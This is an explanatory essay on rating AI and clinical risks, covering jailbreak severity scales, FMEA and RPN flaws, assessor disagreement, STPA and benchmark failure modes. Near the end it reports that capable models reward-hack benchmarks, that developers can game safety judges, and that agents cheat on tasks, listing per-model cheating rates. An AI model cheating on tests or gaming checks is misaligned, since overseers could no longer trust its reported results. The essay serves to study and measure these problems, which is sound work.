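Jailbreaks are hard to score with CVSS because the attacker may not break into anything. The model answers a question it should have refused, and the damage depends on the answer, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those developers, so less established testers are unlikely to be treated better.

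A shared scale would give both sides a common basis for argument. When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5, it published an early draft of such a scale, developed with partners in its Glasswing programme. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capability an attacker gains from it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

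These criteria separate cases that a success rate would lump together. Suppose anyone can paste one jailbreak into a chat window and get a model to answer almost any question, but only with information found in a public library. Another jailbreak takes an expert a week to set up and works for a single subject, but it provides a missing step in making a weapon. The first is broader and easier to use, while the second adds far more to what the attacker can do. Their ranking depends on how a scheme combines the criteria. If it adds points for each, the first might rank higher, because breadth and ease of use could make up for a trivial gain in capability. If it counts breadth and ease only when the gain in capability is substantial, the second will rank higher.

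Ease of use is the closest of the three to a measure of frequency. It affects how many people could use a jailbreak, but the number who actually do also depends on how widely it circulates and how soon the developer blocks it.

### Sorting an agent's failures by severity

Agents also fail without any attacker, and software that monitors them may report thousands of problems a week. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of FMEA that runs while the agent is working. It rates each failure by severity, probability (how likely it is to happen or recur) and exposure (how many parts of the system it affects and for how long). Exposure replaces FMEA's detection rating, which makes sense because the monitor has already caught these failures.

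Severity has four levels, adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing. A critical failure goes to a person before anyone relies on the result. Staff check a sample of marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones.

Boston and colleagues tried the method on an unfinished system that reviews the accounts of fictional companies. In 220 runs, the monitors reported 10,453 problems. A single bug, which made the system read every document as an invoice, accounted for 10,057 of them. One fix could eliminate all of those reports, but the raw count would make the bug look like an extremely frequent failure. Assessors should therefore group reports by cause before they estimate a probability.

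The method sent 243 reports to people and left the rest to automatic tracking, which greatly reduced the number people had to review. However, 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the test setup, in which hidden computer files doubled the monitor's expected document count, leaving 23 for a person to investigate. The monitors' results were also no different when the accounts contained deliberately planted errors, because the system's basic defects masked them. The method can't help with failures that no monitor reports.

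Only severity determined where the reports went. Boston and colleagues left out probability and exposure because estimating them requires experience with a deployed system. So the trial supports sending severe reports to people first, but it provides no evidence that combining all three ratings would sort reports better.

### Following a failure along its path

An agent's failure often passes through several parts of a system before it does harm, and a safeguard can stop it at some points but not others. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, score the whole path. In their example of a warehouse robot, a false sensor reading corrupts the robot's data, its planning slows down, it misses the deadline for stopping, and it hits something. The formula is:

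Residual risk = (F × R × E × S × A) ÷ K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how reachable the system is, and E is how feasible the attack is. S is the severity of the final outcome only, so that analysts don't count the same harm at every step. A is how far the damage spreads along the way. K measures the safeguards by dividing the probability of catastrophe without them by the probability with them.

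Karim and colleagues find K by modelling the system as moving between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, and calculating how likely it is to reach the catastrophic state within a set time. For the robot, that time is three quarters of a second and K is 1.53. The safeguards cut the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%.

The clinic can calculate K from its own counts. The clinicians' check cuts the wrong doses that reach patients from 20 a month to two, so K is 10. When tired clinicians let five through, K falls to 4 and the residual risk is 2.5 times as high. The RPN rises only from 100 to 120, because a miss rate of 25% moves the detection rating from 5 to 6. K is a ratio of probabilities, so it reflects the increase in risk more fully than the ratings do.

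However, K measures only the relative reduction in probability. It is 2 whether safeguards cut the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 40% or from 0.8% to 0.4%. The other factors in the score have to account for that hundredfold difference.

The final scores look more precise than they are. The robot scores 2,563,283 and a bank's document-processing agent scores 966,412, but these figures depend on default values for severity and the other factors. Karim and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparison. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain inputs, 5% of the robot's scores were above 6.7 million. The comparison of safeguards is more useful. Weakening detection or the emergency response raises the robot's risk most, while detection matters most for the bank's agent.

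This formula explicitly includes frequency, F, but the analyst still has to estimate it. If the estimate is ten times too high, so is the score.

### Whether confidence belongs in the score

Testers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another has failed, and the judge can be wrong. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, include its confidence in the score. The judge rates a failure's severity, breadth and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. With the weights that they chose for their experiments, the rule is:

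Score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × breadth + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Failures that score at least 4.2 get the top priority, P0. The minimum scores for P1 and P2 are 3.2 and 2.0, and anything lower is P3. Reproducibility is the closest measure of frequency here, but a failure that recurs every time a tester repeats the same strange message may never occur in ordinary use.

Suppose the judge reviews two of the clinic's test drafts. One may contain an overdose, but the judge can't tell whether the dose suits that patient. The other plainly shows another patient's diagnosis. The last column of the table leaves out confidence and scales up the other three weights so they add up to 1.

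| Finding | Severity | Breadth | Reproducibility | Confidence | Score | Score without confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible overdose | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.95 (P1) | 4.44 (P0) |
| Another patient's diagnosis | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.20 (P0) | 4.00 (P1) |

Including confidence reverses the order. Confidence also has more influence than its weight of 0.20 suggests, because it starts at 0 while the other ratings start at 1. Moving from no confidence to full confidence adds one point to the score, as much as moving from the narrowest failure to the broadest. A drop in confidence from 1.0 to 0.65 cancels out one level of severity.

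The rule is defensible because judges raise false alarms, and repairing faults that don't exist leaves engineers less time for real ones. If the clinic is deciding what to repair first, the certain disclosure is a reasonable choice.

But when the clinic decides what to check first, low confidence in a finding is a reason to check it sooner. A pharmacist could look up the dose in a few minutes and either dismiss the finding or confirm a potentially fatal error. Mercolli and colleagues gave an unknown detection rate the worst rating, and OWASP likewise assumes that safeguards are weak until somebody shows otherwise. Assuming the worst is the better default for a safety assessment.

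Even if the judge were always right, a weighted sum would still let high ratings in some columns make up for a low one in another. A harmless quirk with a severity of 1 scores 3.6 and gets P1 if it is widespread and reproducible and the judge is certain. A possible death, with a severity of 5, scores only 2.7 and gets P2 if breadth and reproducibility are both 1 and the judge is 50% confident. The clinic should keep confidence in a separate column, use it to decide who looks at a finding next, and have a person check every finding of the highest severity, whatever its total.

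## How far assessors agree on the scores

The clinic rated the missed urgent symptom 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, for an RPN of 162. Other competent assessors might differ by a point on each rating, so the RPN could be anywhere from 80 (8 × 2 × 5) to 280 (10 × 4 × 7). If the clinic acted on every failure that scored at least 100, an assessor who scored this one 80 would leave it alone, while one who scored it 280 would put it at the top of the list, above the worse replies for non-native speakers, which scored 240.

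The assessors should first settle their disagreement about whether at least 25 drafts in 10,000 miss an urgent symptom. If they agree that this many do, the failure is above the cut-off whatever they think about severity and detection, because only three of the 27 possible combinations of ratings give a product below 100, and all three have an occurrence rating of 2.

### Why ratings differ

Vague anchors are one cause of disagreement, but assessors also disagree when every answer has a written definition, as in CVSS. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) found in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that 196 users of version 3.1 answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common flaws, such as where the attacker has to be and whether another person has to act. Nine months later, 59 of these users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity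 ratings. The flaws and definitions hadn't changed, so some of the disagreement between people is probably noise that would also appear if one person rated the same flaws twice.

Anchors that specify rates still leave room for judgment. Suppose a patient mentions a numb arm at the end of a message about a repeat prescription, and the draft reply deals with the prescription and adds "call us if you feel unwell". If one assessor counts this as a missed urgent symptom and another doesn't, they will report different rates from the same drafts.

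Assessors also imagine different outcomes. On the clinic's severity scale, they score the worst realistic effect. For a missed symptom, one assessor may think of a fatal heart attack (10) and another of a stroke that leaves lasting disability (8). In one of the hospital studies described below, the organisers instead advised the teams to score the most common effect they expected.

Assessors' professional backgrounds affect which failures they have seen and how seriously they take them. A receptionist who answers calls from confused patients may give unclear wording a higher risk score than a doctor would. Some assessors may also have a stake in the result, such as a developer who would have to fix the failure.

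### Two hospital teams, one process

Shebl's *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010) tested whether two teams would reach the same results. Fourteen staff from one English hospital trust formed two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams analysed how the trust's hospitals use vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. They had the same start and end points, ground rules and ten-point scales, and each team agreed its scores by consensus over four 90-minute meetings.

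The teams drew similar maps of the process and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. None of the 17 had the same RPN. These are some of them:

| Failure listed by both teams | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
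| Patient has no tube in place for the drug | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Doctor doesn't check the blood results | 168 | 280 |

The RPNs of the shared failures added up to 1,165 for the first team and 4,518 for the second. The teams also ranked the failures differently, which would not have happened if the second team had simply been stricter. The unwritten prescription was one of the first team's highest-scoring shared failures and the second team's lowest. Across the 17 pairs, the rank correlation is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The teams' five top-ranked failures did not overlap.

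With a fixed cut-off, these differences would have given the two teams very different workloads. At a limit of 168, the first team would have had three failures to deal with and the second team 34. At a limit of 200, the first team would have had none.

The detection ratings account for much of the gap. Over their full lists, the second team's total RPN was more than three times the first team's. When Shebl multiplied only the other two ratings, the totals were 1,238 and 2,056, a ratio of about 1.7. The teams' membership may also have contributed, since the first team included a laboratory manager and the second had four pharmacists, but a comparison of two teams can't separate that from chance.

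Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' scores with three years of the trust's incident reports. Twenty-two reports were relevant, and 13 matched a failure the teams had listed. Those reports recorded no harm or minor harm, whereas the teams had mostly given the same failures a severity of 5 to 7. The teams also expected most of the failures at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports expected similar events about once a year.

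This doesn't prove that the teams exaggerated, because staff report only a small fraction of errors and 13 mild outcomes are weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be. The reports do show that both teams overlooked omitted doses, which were involved in seven of the nine unmatched incidents.

### Language models as scorers

Assessors might try a language model because it can rate a long list in minutes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston that plans radiotherapy automatically. Members of an expert team asked four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose failure modes and rate them from 1 to 10. Of the 190 failure modes proposed, the team removed 44 that were vague or irrelevant and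 67 duplicates, which left 79 that earlier expert analyses of the tool had not included. The experts then agreed on their own scores without looking at the models' scores during the discussion.

The models' mean scores were higher than the experts' for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and for detectability (5.4 against 2.8), where a higher score means a failure is harder to catch. Their mean score for occurrence was slightly lower (2.8 against 3.3). The mean risk priority number (RPN) was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts.

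The models and the experts also ranked the failures differently. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which measures how often two scorers rank the same failure higher when comparing a pair. Chance would give 0.5, though they call the result modest agreement. Scaling down the models' scores therefore couldn't have recovered the experts' ranking.

Nobody knows whether the experts or the models were right, because the study didn't count how often the 79 failures happen or test how often staff catch them. The experts had at least three years' experience with the tool and knew its checks, which is a good reason to trust their detection ratings over a model's. But some of them had helped develop this kind of software, and they were rating failures that earlier experts had left out, in some cases perhaps because they seemed minor. The team also raised the models' average by keeping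 the higher RPN when models proposed the same failure with different RPNs. Each team member wrote their own prompts, so the results don't show how any one model would score under a standard procedure.

The study gives better support for using models to find failures than to score them. A model proposed the failure that the experts ranked highest (RPN 360), in which staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the experts' ten highest-scored failures and found several plausible, though they thought their own safeguards made many of them unlikely.

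In cybersecurity, the models may have erred in the opposite direction. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 professionals and five models to rate 18 descriptions of a company's security practices from 0 to 10. The models' average was 1.94 and the humans' 3.60, but the two sets of averages tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81. Assessors therefore can't assume that models are always harsh or lenient.

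Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated the risks, but this assumes that the human average is correct. The humans disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, which is larger than the 1.66-point gap between the human and model averages. Senior staff and specialists gave an average score of 3.87, and everyone else 3.12.

### Rating real outputs

Assessors sometimes agree better when they rate something a system has written than when they rate an imagined failure. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 transcripts from one kind of test and 50 responses from another. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.91 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the responses. A value of 1 means all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items,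 and a value near 0 means almost all of it comes from the raters. One expert was consistently stricter than the other two, which a team can spot and allow for.

But a study much closer to the clinic's situation found poor agreement. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters judged chatbot answers for patients recovering from back surgery. For patient safety, the intraclass correlation was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.49 for the average of all three. Part of the difference from FUSE may be due to the answers being more alike, which lowers the intraclass correlation even if the raters are equally careful. Whatever the cause, one clinician's safety rating of one reply would be weak evidence.

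Percentage agreement can make a model judge look better than it is. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores with two experts' verdicts on whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. The model and the experts agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. If nearly all the dialogues are harmful, a judge that calls every dialogue harmful will agree with the experts most of the time without distinguishing harmful dialogues from harmless ones.

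More elaborate systems haven't removed the problem. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several model agents, with medical, ethical and legal roles, check chatbot answers to patients. With access to reference documents, the system matched the experts on all three kinds of risk in 76 of 126 cases.

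A model is useful to the clinic as an extra rater because its ratings may reveal something the staff have missed. The model shouldn't replace the staff or settle their disagreements until the clinic has compared the model's ratings with the number of failures it has counted.

### Reducing the disagreement and what it costs

The simplest remedy is for everyone to rate alone before the discussion, but people need time set aside for it. Shebl's first team chose to score the failures individually between meetings, but only two of the seven members sent their scores back. Setting aside ten minutes for individual scoring at the start of a meeting would probably work better.

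The team then has to combine the ratings into one. If five assessors rate occurrence 2, 3, 3, 3 and 8, the median is 3 and the 8 has no effect. That helps if the assessor who gave the 8 misread the scale, but not if that assessor is the only nurse who deals with the failure every day. The team can discuss the ratings to find out which is true.

The choice between averaging scores and agreeing on them through discussion also changes the results. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures*, had one hospital team score 30 failures in chemotherapy both ways. Almost twice as many failures scored above the cut-off by consensus as by averaging individual scores. They prefer consensus because members hear each other's reasons, but they had no independent measure of which scores were more accurate. Shebl's two teams both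 used consensus and still reached very different results, so agreement within a team doesn't guarantee that another team would agree.

Discussion also takes a lot of staff time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) recommends 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first, narrowly defined FMEA. For a team of seven, that is 70 to 105 hours of staff time.

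Structured expert elicitation is meant to let experts exchange reasons without the social pressure. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, discusses the differences with the group, and then makes a second estimate in private. The facilitator averages the second estimates. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

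The clinic could use the IDEA protocol to ask assessors how many drafts in 10,000 miss an urgent symptom, then convert the answer into a rating. The protocol needs a trained facilitator and at least two rounds, so it suits a few disputed ratings rather than the whole table. Neither Shebl nor Ashley and Armitage tried these methods, so the benefit for FMEA scores is still untested.

Outside assessors have less of a stake in the result, but they know less about the process and may be hard to recruit. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health professionals to comment on the finished analysis of the two antibiotics, and three replied. One pointed out failures that the analysis had left out, such as not checking for allergies, and disagreed with some of the scores. An outsider can find gaps like these by reading the table, but would need to watch clinicians at work to judge how often they miss an error.

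Enough test data can settle a dispute about occurrence or detection. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) linked an incident reporting system to an FMEA with 23 failure modes. Staff filed 304 reports in 15 months. These justified raising one occurrence rating and could not disprove the other 22, which is much weaker than confirming them. The system never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports may only mean that staff didn't report incidents. The reports also revealed 16 further failure modes.

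The clinic can count missed urgent symptoms itself instead of waiting for reports. In a random sample of 5,000 drafts, an occurrence rating of 2 would mean about 5 to 12 cases, and a rating of 4 about 25 to 50. Reading the sample at two minutes a draft would take about 167 hours. The clinic can't save time by skipping messages about appointments or prescriptions, because patients often mention an urgent symptom in passing. Severity is harder to settle with data, because deaths should be too rare to count.

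The clinic can publish any remaining disagreement with almost no extra work. Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, had two physicists score each failure independently, and their table of high-priority failures gives the gap between the two RPNs. The gaps ranged from 0 to 66, and the cut-off was 100. One failure, importing the wrong image of a patient's body surface, had an RPN of exactly 100 from the averaged ratings and a gap of 65. One of the physicists must therefore have scored it below 75, which a reader could not tell from the 100 alone.

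The clinic could likewise record "RPN 162, range 80 to 280, occurrence disputed" in its register. The range covers only what these assessors believe. If the test with planted errors then gives a detection score of 9, they were all too optimistic about detection.

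## What a ranking can and cannot show about safety

In the clinic's table, unclear wording (168) ranks just above the missed urgent symptom (162), although a missed urgent symptom can kill patients and unclear wording makes them write again. The gap is much smaller than the disagreement between assessors, so another team might well reverse the order. Multiplying the ratings is also part of the problem, because it can produce odd rankings even when everyone agrees on the ratings.

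### What multiplication does to the ratings

Multiplying three whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 gives only 120 possible scores, as Wheeler pointed out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011). Most of these scores are below 500, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. A score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, even though it is only 36% of the maximum.

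Very different failures can share a score, as Barsalou's two did at 120. Wheeler describes two that score 360 on the car industry's scales. One makes about one vehicle in three unsafe without warning, but engineers have a moderately high chance of detecting it during design. The other only spoils the fit and finish of one vehicle in three, but engineers can't detect it during design. On the clinic's scales, a failure that does lasting harm (8), affects 25 to 49 drafts in 10,000 (3) and gets past the clinician 30% to 44% of the time (7) would score 168, the same as unclear wording.

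Wheeler blames such ties on multiplying ordinal ratings. An occurrence rating of 8 means about a hundred times as many affected drafts as a rating of 2, but it raises the product only fourfold. If detection is equal, a failure that can kill and affects 10 to 24 drafts in 10,000 gets the same score as one that does mild harm and affects 50 to 99. The clinic is in effect treating one possible death as equal to four or five cases of mild harm, though nobody there ever discussed that trade-off.

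The clinic can test how much the ranking depends on the labels by replacing the severity ratings 8, 9 and 10 with 12, 20 and 40. The failures keep the same order of severity, so the new labels fit the assessors' judgments as well as the old ones. The ranking changes considerably, as the middle column below shows. The last column follows Wheeler's proposal, which sorts failures by severity, then breaks ties by occurrence and then by detection. That method uses only the order of the ratings, so relabelling that keeps the order cannot change the ranking.

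| Failure mode | Original RPN | RPN with new severity labels | Severity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse replies for non-native speakers | 240 (1st) | 240 (3rd) | 4th |
| Unclear wording | 168 (2nd) | 168 (4th) | 5th |
| Missed urgent symptom | 162 (3rd) | 360 (2nd) | 2nd |
| Wrong dose | 100 (4th) | 400 (1st) | 1st |
| Another patient's data shown | 72 (5th) | 108 (5th) | 3rd |
| Slow response | 14 (6th) | 14 (6th) | 6th |

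The missed symptom stays in the top three and the slow response stays last, while every other failure moves by at least two places. If the clinic could relabel all three scales, only one of the 15 pairs of failures would be certain to keep its order. Unclear wording would always outrank slow response, because it has the higher rating in every column. In every other pair, each failure has the higher rating in at least one column, so the clinic could choose labels that rank either one first.

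Sorting by severity first also makes a trade-off, and an extreme one, because it ranks a once-a-century danger to life above lasting harm that arises every day. In a comment on Wheeler's article, Christopher Vallee compares work at 1,000 feet with work at 10 feet. A fall from 1,000 feet is worse, but if the firm controls that work well and has 60 incidents a month at 10 feet, the work at 10 feet needs the attention.

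Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) makes similar objections to the product and adds that small changes affect it more in some cases than in others. Suppose the clinic's assistant now shows another patient's data in nine out of 10,000 drafts. A tenth such draft would raise the occurrence rating from 1 to 2 and double the score to 144, ranking this failure above the wrong dose. Another 14 would not change the score. For unclear wording, it can take as many as 1,500 more drafts to raise the occurrence rating by one point, which adds only 21 points to the score.

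### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Sorting failures into the broad bands of a risk matrix causes related problems, even if the team never multiplies scores. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give very different risks the same level and rate the smaller of two risks higher.

A risk matrix might have one band for 10 to 99 patients a month and another for 10 to 99 days of illness per patient. A failure that makes 10 patients ill for 10 days each causes 100 days of illness. One that makes 99 patients ill for 99 days each causes 9,801 days but falls in the same cell. A third failure, which makes nine patients ill for 90 days each, causes 810 days, about eight times as many as the first. It may still get a lower level than the first, because nine patients fall in the band below.

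Cox showed that risk matrices do worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A matrix can then lead to worse decisions than picking at random. The clinic's list fits this pattern, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between its severity and occurrence ratings (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Many other safety lists probably do too, because a failure that was both common and deadly would usually have kept the product out of use.

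### Scores as the start of a discussion

People who defend risk scores often concede that the arithmetic is flawed but argue that this matters little. One reader of Wheeler's article complains that debates about scoring distract teams from the purpose of the exercise, which is to think hard about their risks and decide what to do. Another calls the RPN an aid to engineering judgment. On this view, a strange result is useful because it makes the team say what it cares about, as when someone at the clinic objects that unclear wording is ranked above a missed emergency.

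Wheeler calls RPNs "utter and complete nonsense" but accepts, in a reply to readers, that an FMEA can be worth doing before production, when a team has no data, to check whether it has overlooked anything. Both sides therefore agree that listing possible failures can be useful, though they disagree about multiplying the ratings.

The defence is convincing for the people who took part in the discussion, because they know which ratings were guesses. It doesn't apply to a manager who receives the sorted list a month later, or to a company rule that requires action at a score of 100, because neither involves any discussion. A team can also have the discussion without multiplying the three ratings, by reading them side by side or by using a look-up table such as the car industry's Action Priority.

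### What lies outside the order

Even a perfect ranking only compares the listed failures with one another. Suppose the clinic ranks the assistant's failures by the number of patients each one harms, and an update then cuts every number to a hundredth. The ranking stays the same, so someone who saw only the ranking could not tell a dangerous assistant from one that is a hundred times safer.

For the same reason, a low rank doesn't make a failure acceptable. The clinic's fifth-ranked failure, another patient's data in a draft, is near the bottom of the table but could still happen nine times a month. The clinic estimates that clinicians miss 60% to 79% of such cases, so up to seven patients a month could receive somebody else's medical details.

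The list may also be missing entries. Shebl's two hospital teams each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so together they found 83. Biologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method can be applied here. The second team found 34% of the failures on the first team's list. If it also found 34% of all the failures, the total would be about 147, and about 64 of them would be on neither list.

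This estimate is rough. It assumes that all failures are equally easy to think of, but some are hard for anybody to think of, which would make the true total higher. The teams may also have described the same failure differently without anyone noticing, which would make it lower. Still, a single ranked list of 50 failures doesn't show that a second team would produce 33 new ones.

### Splitting a failure and adding up small ones

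A ranking also depends on how assessors divide failures into rows. The clinic's top entry, worse replies for non-native speakers, scores 6 × 5 × 8 = 240. Suppose this failure affects 120 drafts in 10,000, divided equally among three language groups. If the clinic gives each group its own row, each row has 40 affected drafts and an occurrence rating of 3, and scores 6 × 3 × 8 = 144. All three rows then rank below unclear wording and the missed symptom, and with a cut-off of 150 none of them would require action, although patients get the same replies as before.

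Totals are no more stable. The six original scores add up to 756, and the eight scores after the split add up to 948. A manager who tracked the total would conclude that the assistant had become more dangerous.

Splitting can still be worthwhile if the clinic calculates each group's failure rate from that group's drafts alone. Suppose one language group accounts for 500 of the 10,000 drafts. Its 40 poor replies are 8% of its total, which gets an occurrence rating of 7. For those patients the failure scores 336, above the original 240. The clinic should report rates within each group as well as overall. A reviewer should ask whether anyone split or merged rows after seeing the scores.

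Small risks also add up. If the assistant could cause a death in fifty different ways, each with a probability of one in a million per draft, then at 10,000 drafts a month each would happen about once in eight years. An assessor might reasonably rank each near the bottom of the table. Together, though, they have a probability of about one in 20,000 per draft, or one death every two months. No single row shows that total, and deleting the lowest-ranked rows to shorten the table would hide it completely. To find it, the clinic has to add the probabilities, because a sum of scores is not a probability.

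### Comparing FMEA with STPA

Some failures don't belong to any one part or step, so a list built step by step tends to leave them out. Analysts can look for these failures directly with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. They begin with the losses people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each instruction in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, and then look for causes.

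*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary. FMEA divides a system into parts and rates them. STPA considers the connections between parts but doesn't estimate likelihood, so it doesn't rank its results.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on AI models that turn text into images in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then used each method to analyse how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with its safety filters, and how a film-maker uses the finished product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. The FMEAs produced 47 failure modes and the STPAs produced 47 unsafe control actions, though none of the lists was meant to be complete.

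Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might fail to draw what artists from those groups asked for. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use. It also revealed that no feedback loop gave the product team the results of the image filters another team had designed. FMEA missed these problems between teams, but it was especially thorough about the individual steps, with separate entries for a filter that removes nothing, too little or too much.

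The study is stronger evidence that the two methods find different problems than that either finds more of them. The same person led both sets of analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. Neither method helped much with the inside of the image model, which is hard to divide into parts or to draw as a set of controls.

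In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later applied STPA to three AI projects, including a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They concluded that STPA can reveal hazards that build up from several separate issues, an accumulation that a ranked list hides.

At the clinic, an STPA diagram would include the manager who decides how many drafts each clinician checks per hour. Suppose the manager raises that number because the assistant seems to be saving time. Patients complain about wrong replies to the reception desk, and the manager never sees the complaints. No part of this chain has failed, and the FMEA would record only its last link, as a worse detection rating for tired clinicians. The STPA points to two remedies that aren't in the FMEA table, a limit on drafts per hour and a way for complaints to reach the manager. The clinic could add these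 findings to the FMEA list, although it may have to leave some occurrence ratings blank.

### How benchmark results mislead

Assessors also use rankings of whole models, for instance when the clinic compares suppliers. These rankings usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for marking the answers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* presents BenchRisk, a method that treats a benchmark as a product that can fail. A failure mode is anything that could lead a user to a wrong or unsupported conclusion about a model. The researchers reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and found 57 failure modes.

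Developers can inflate their scores on some safety benchmarks. If a benchmark uses a language model as its judge and publishes that model, a developer can build it into the product and block every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product then gets a perfect safety score, even if it still gives harmful answers that the judge wrongly passes. Developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can also keep adjusting a model until its score improves. If a language model wrote the test questions, they may favour some models over others by an unknown amount.

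People can also misread an accurate score. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had nothing to offset the problem of a task defined too broadly for any set of questions to cover. A clinic that reads "medical safety: 94%" may assume that the questions resemble its patients' messages, when they might be exam questions with an urgent symptom in the first line. Some benchmarks also publish scores without a measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether first and second place really differ.

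BenchRisk has some of the weaknesses described above. Experts rate the severity of each failure mode from 0 to 1, assume at first that it will happen, and judge how far each precaution reduces its severity or likelihood. They then multiply severity by likelihood and award points for the reduction. For example, the failure mode of letting people run a benchmark without limit starts with a risk of 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. Restricting testing cuts the likelihood by 0.7 to 0.3, which lowers the risk to 0.24 and earns about 0.6 points. These numbers are expert judgments, not measured probabilities. Points also add up across failure modes, so splitting one failure mode in two could change a benchmark's total.

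When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they agreed on 117 of 196 precautions (kappa 0.53, moderate agreement). The top-ranked benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk. This is a good reason to look at the individual answers behind AILuminate's average of 74 out of 100, though it doesn't show bias.

The individual scores are more useful than the average. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, ranks third with an average of 51. It scores 86 for consistency but only 4 for longevity, which is how well a benchmark holds up as developers learn its contents. The low longevity score should matter a lot to a buyer comparing new models, who would miss it by looking only at the average.

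Models can also exploit a benchmark on their own by getting a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* that it emerges spontaneously in the most capable models. From past incidents, they identified eight recurring flaws in tests for AI agents and turned them into a checklist for test designers. A capability ranking may place an agent that cheats above one that doesn't.

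### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating agents

Gray Swan measures the cheating itself. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Some of the results, including those that Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), are:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
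|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

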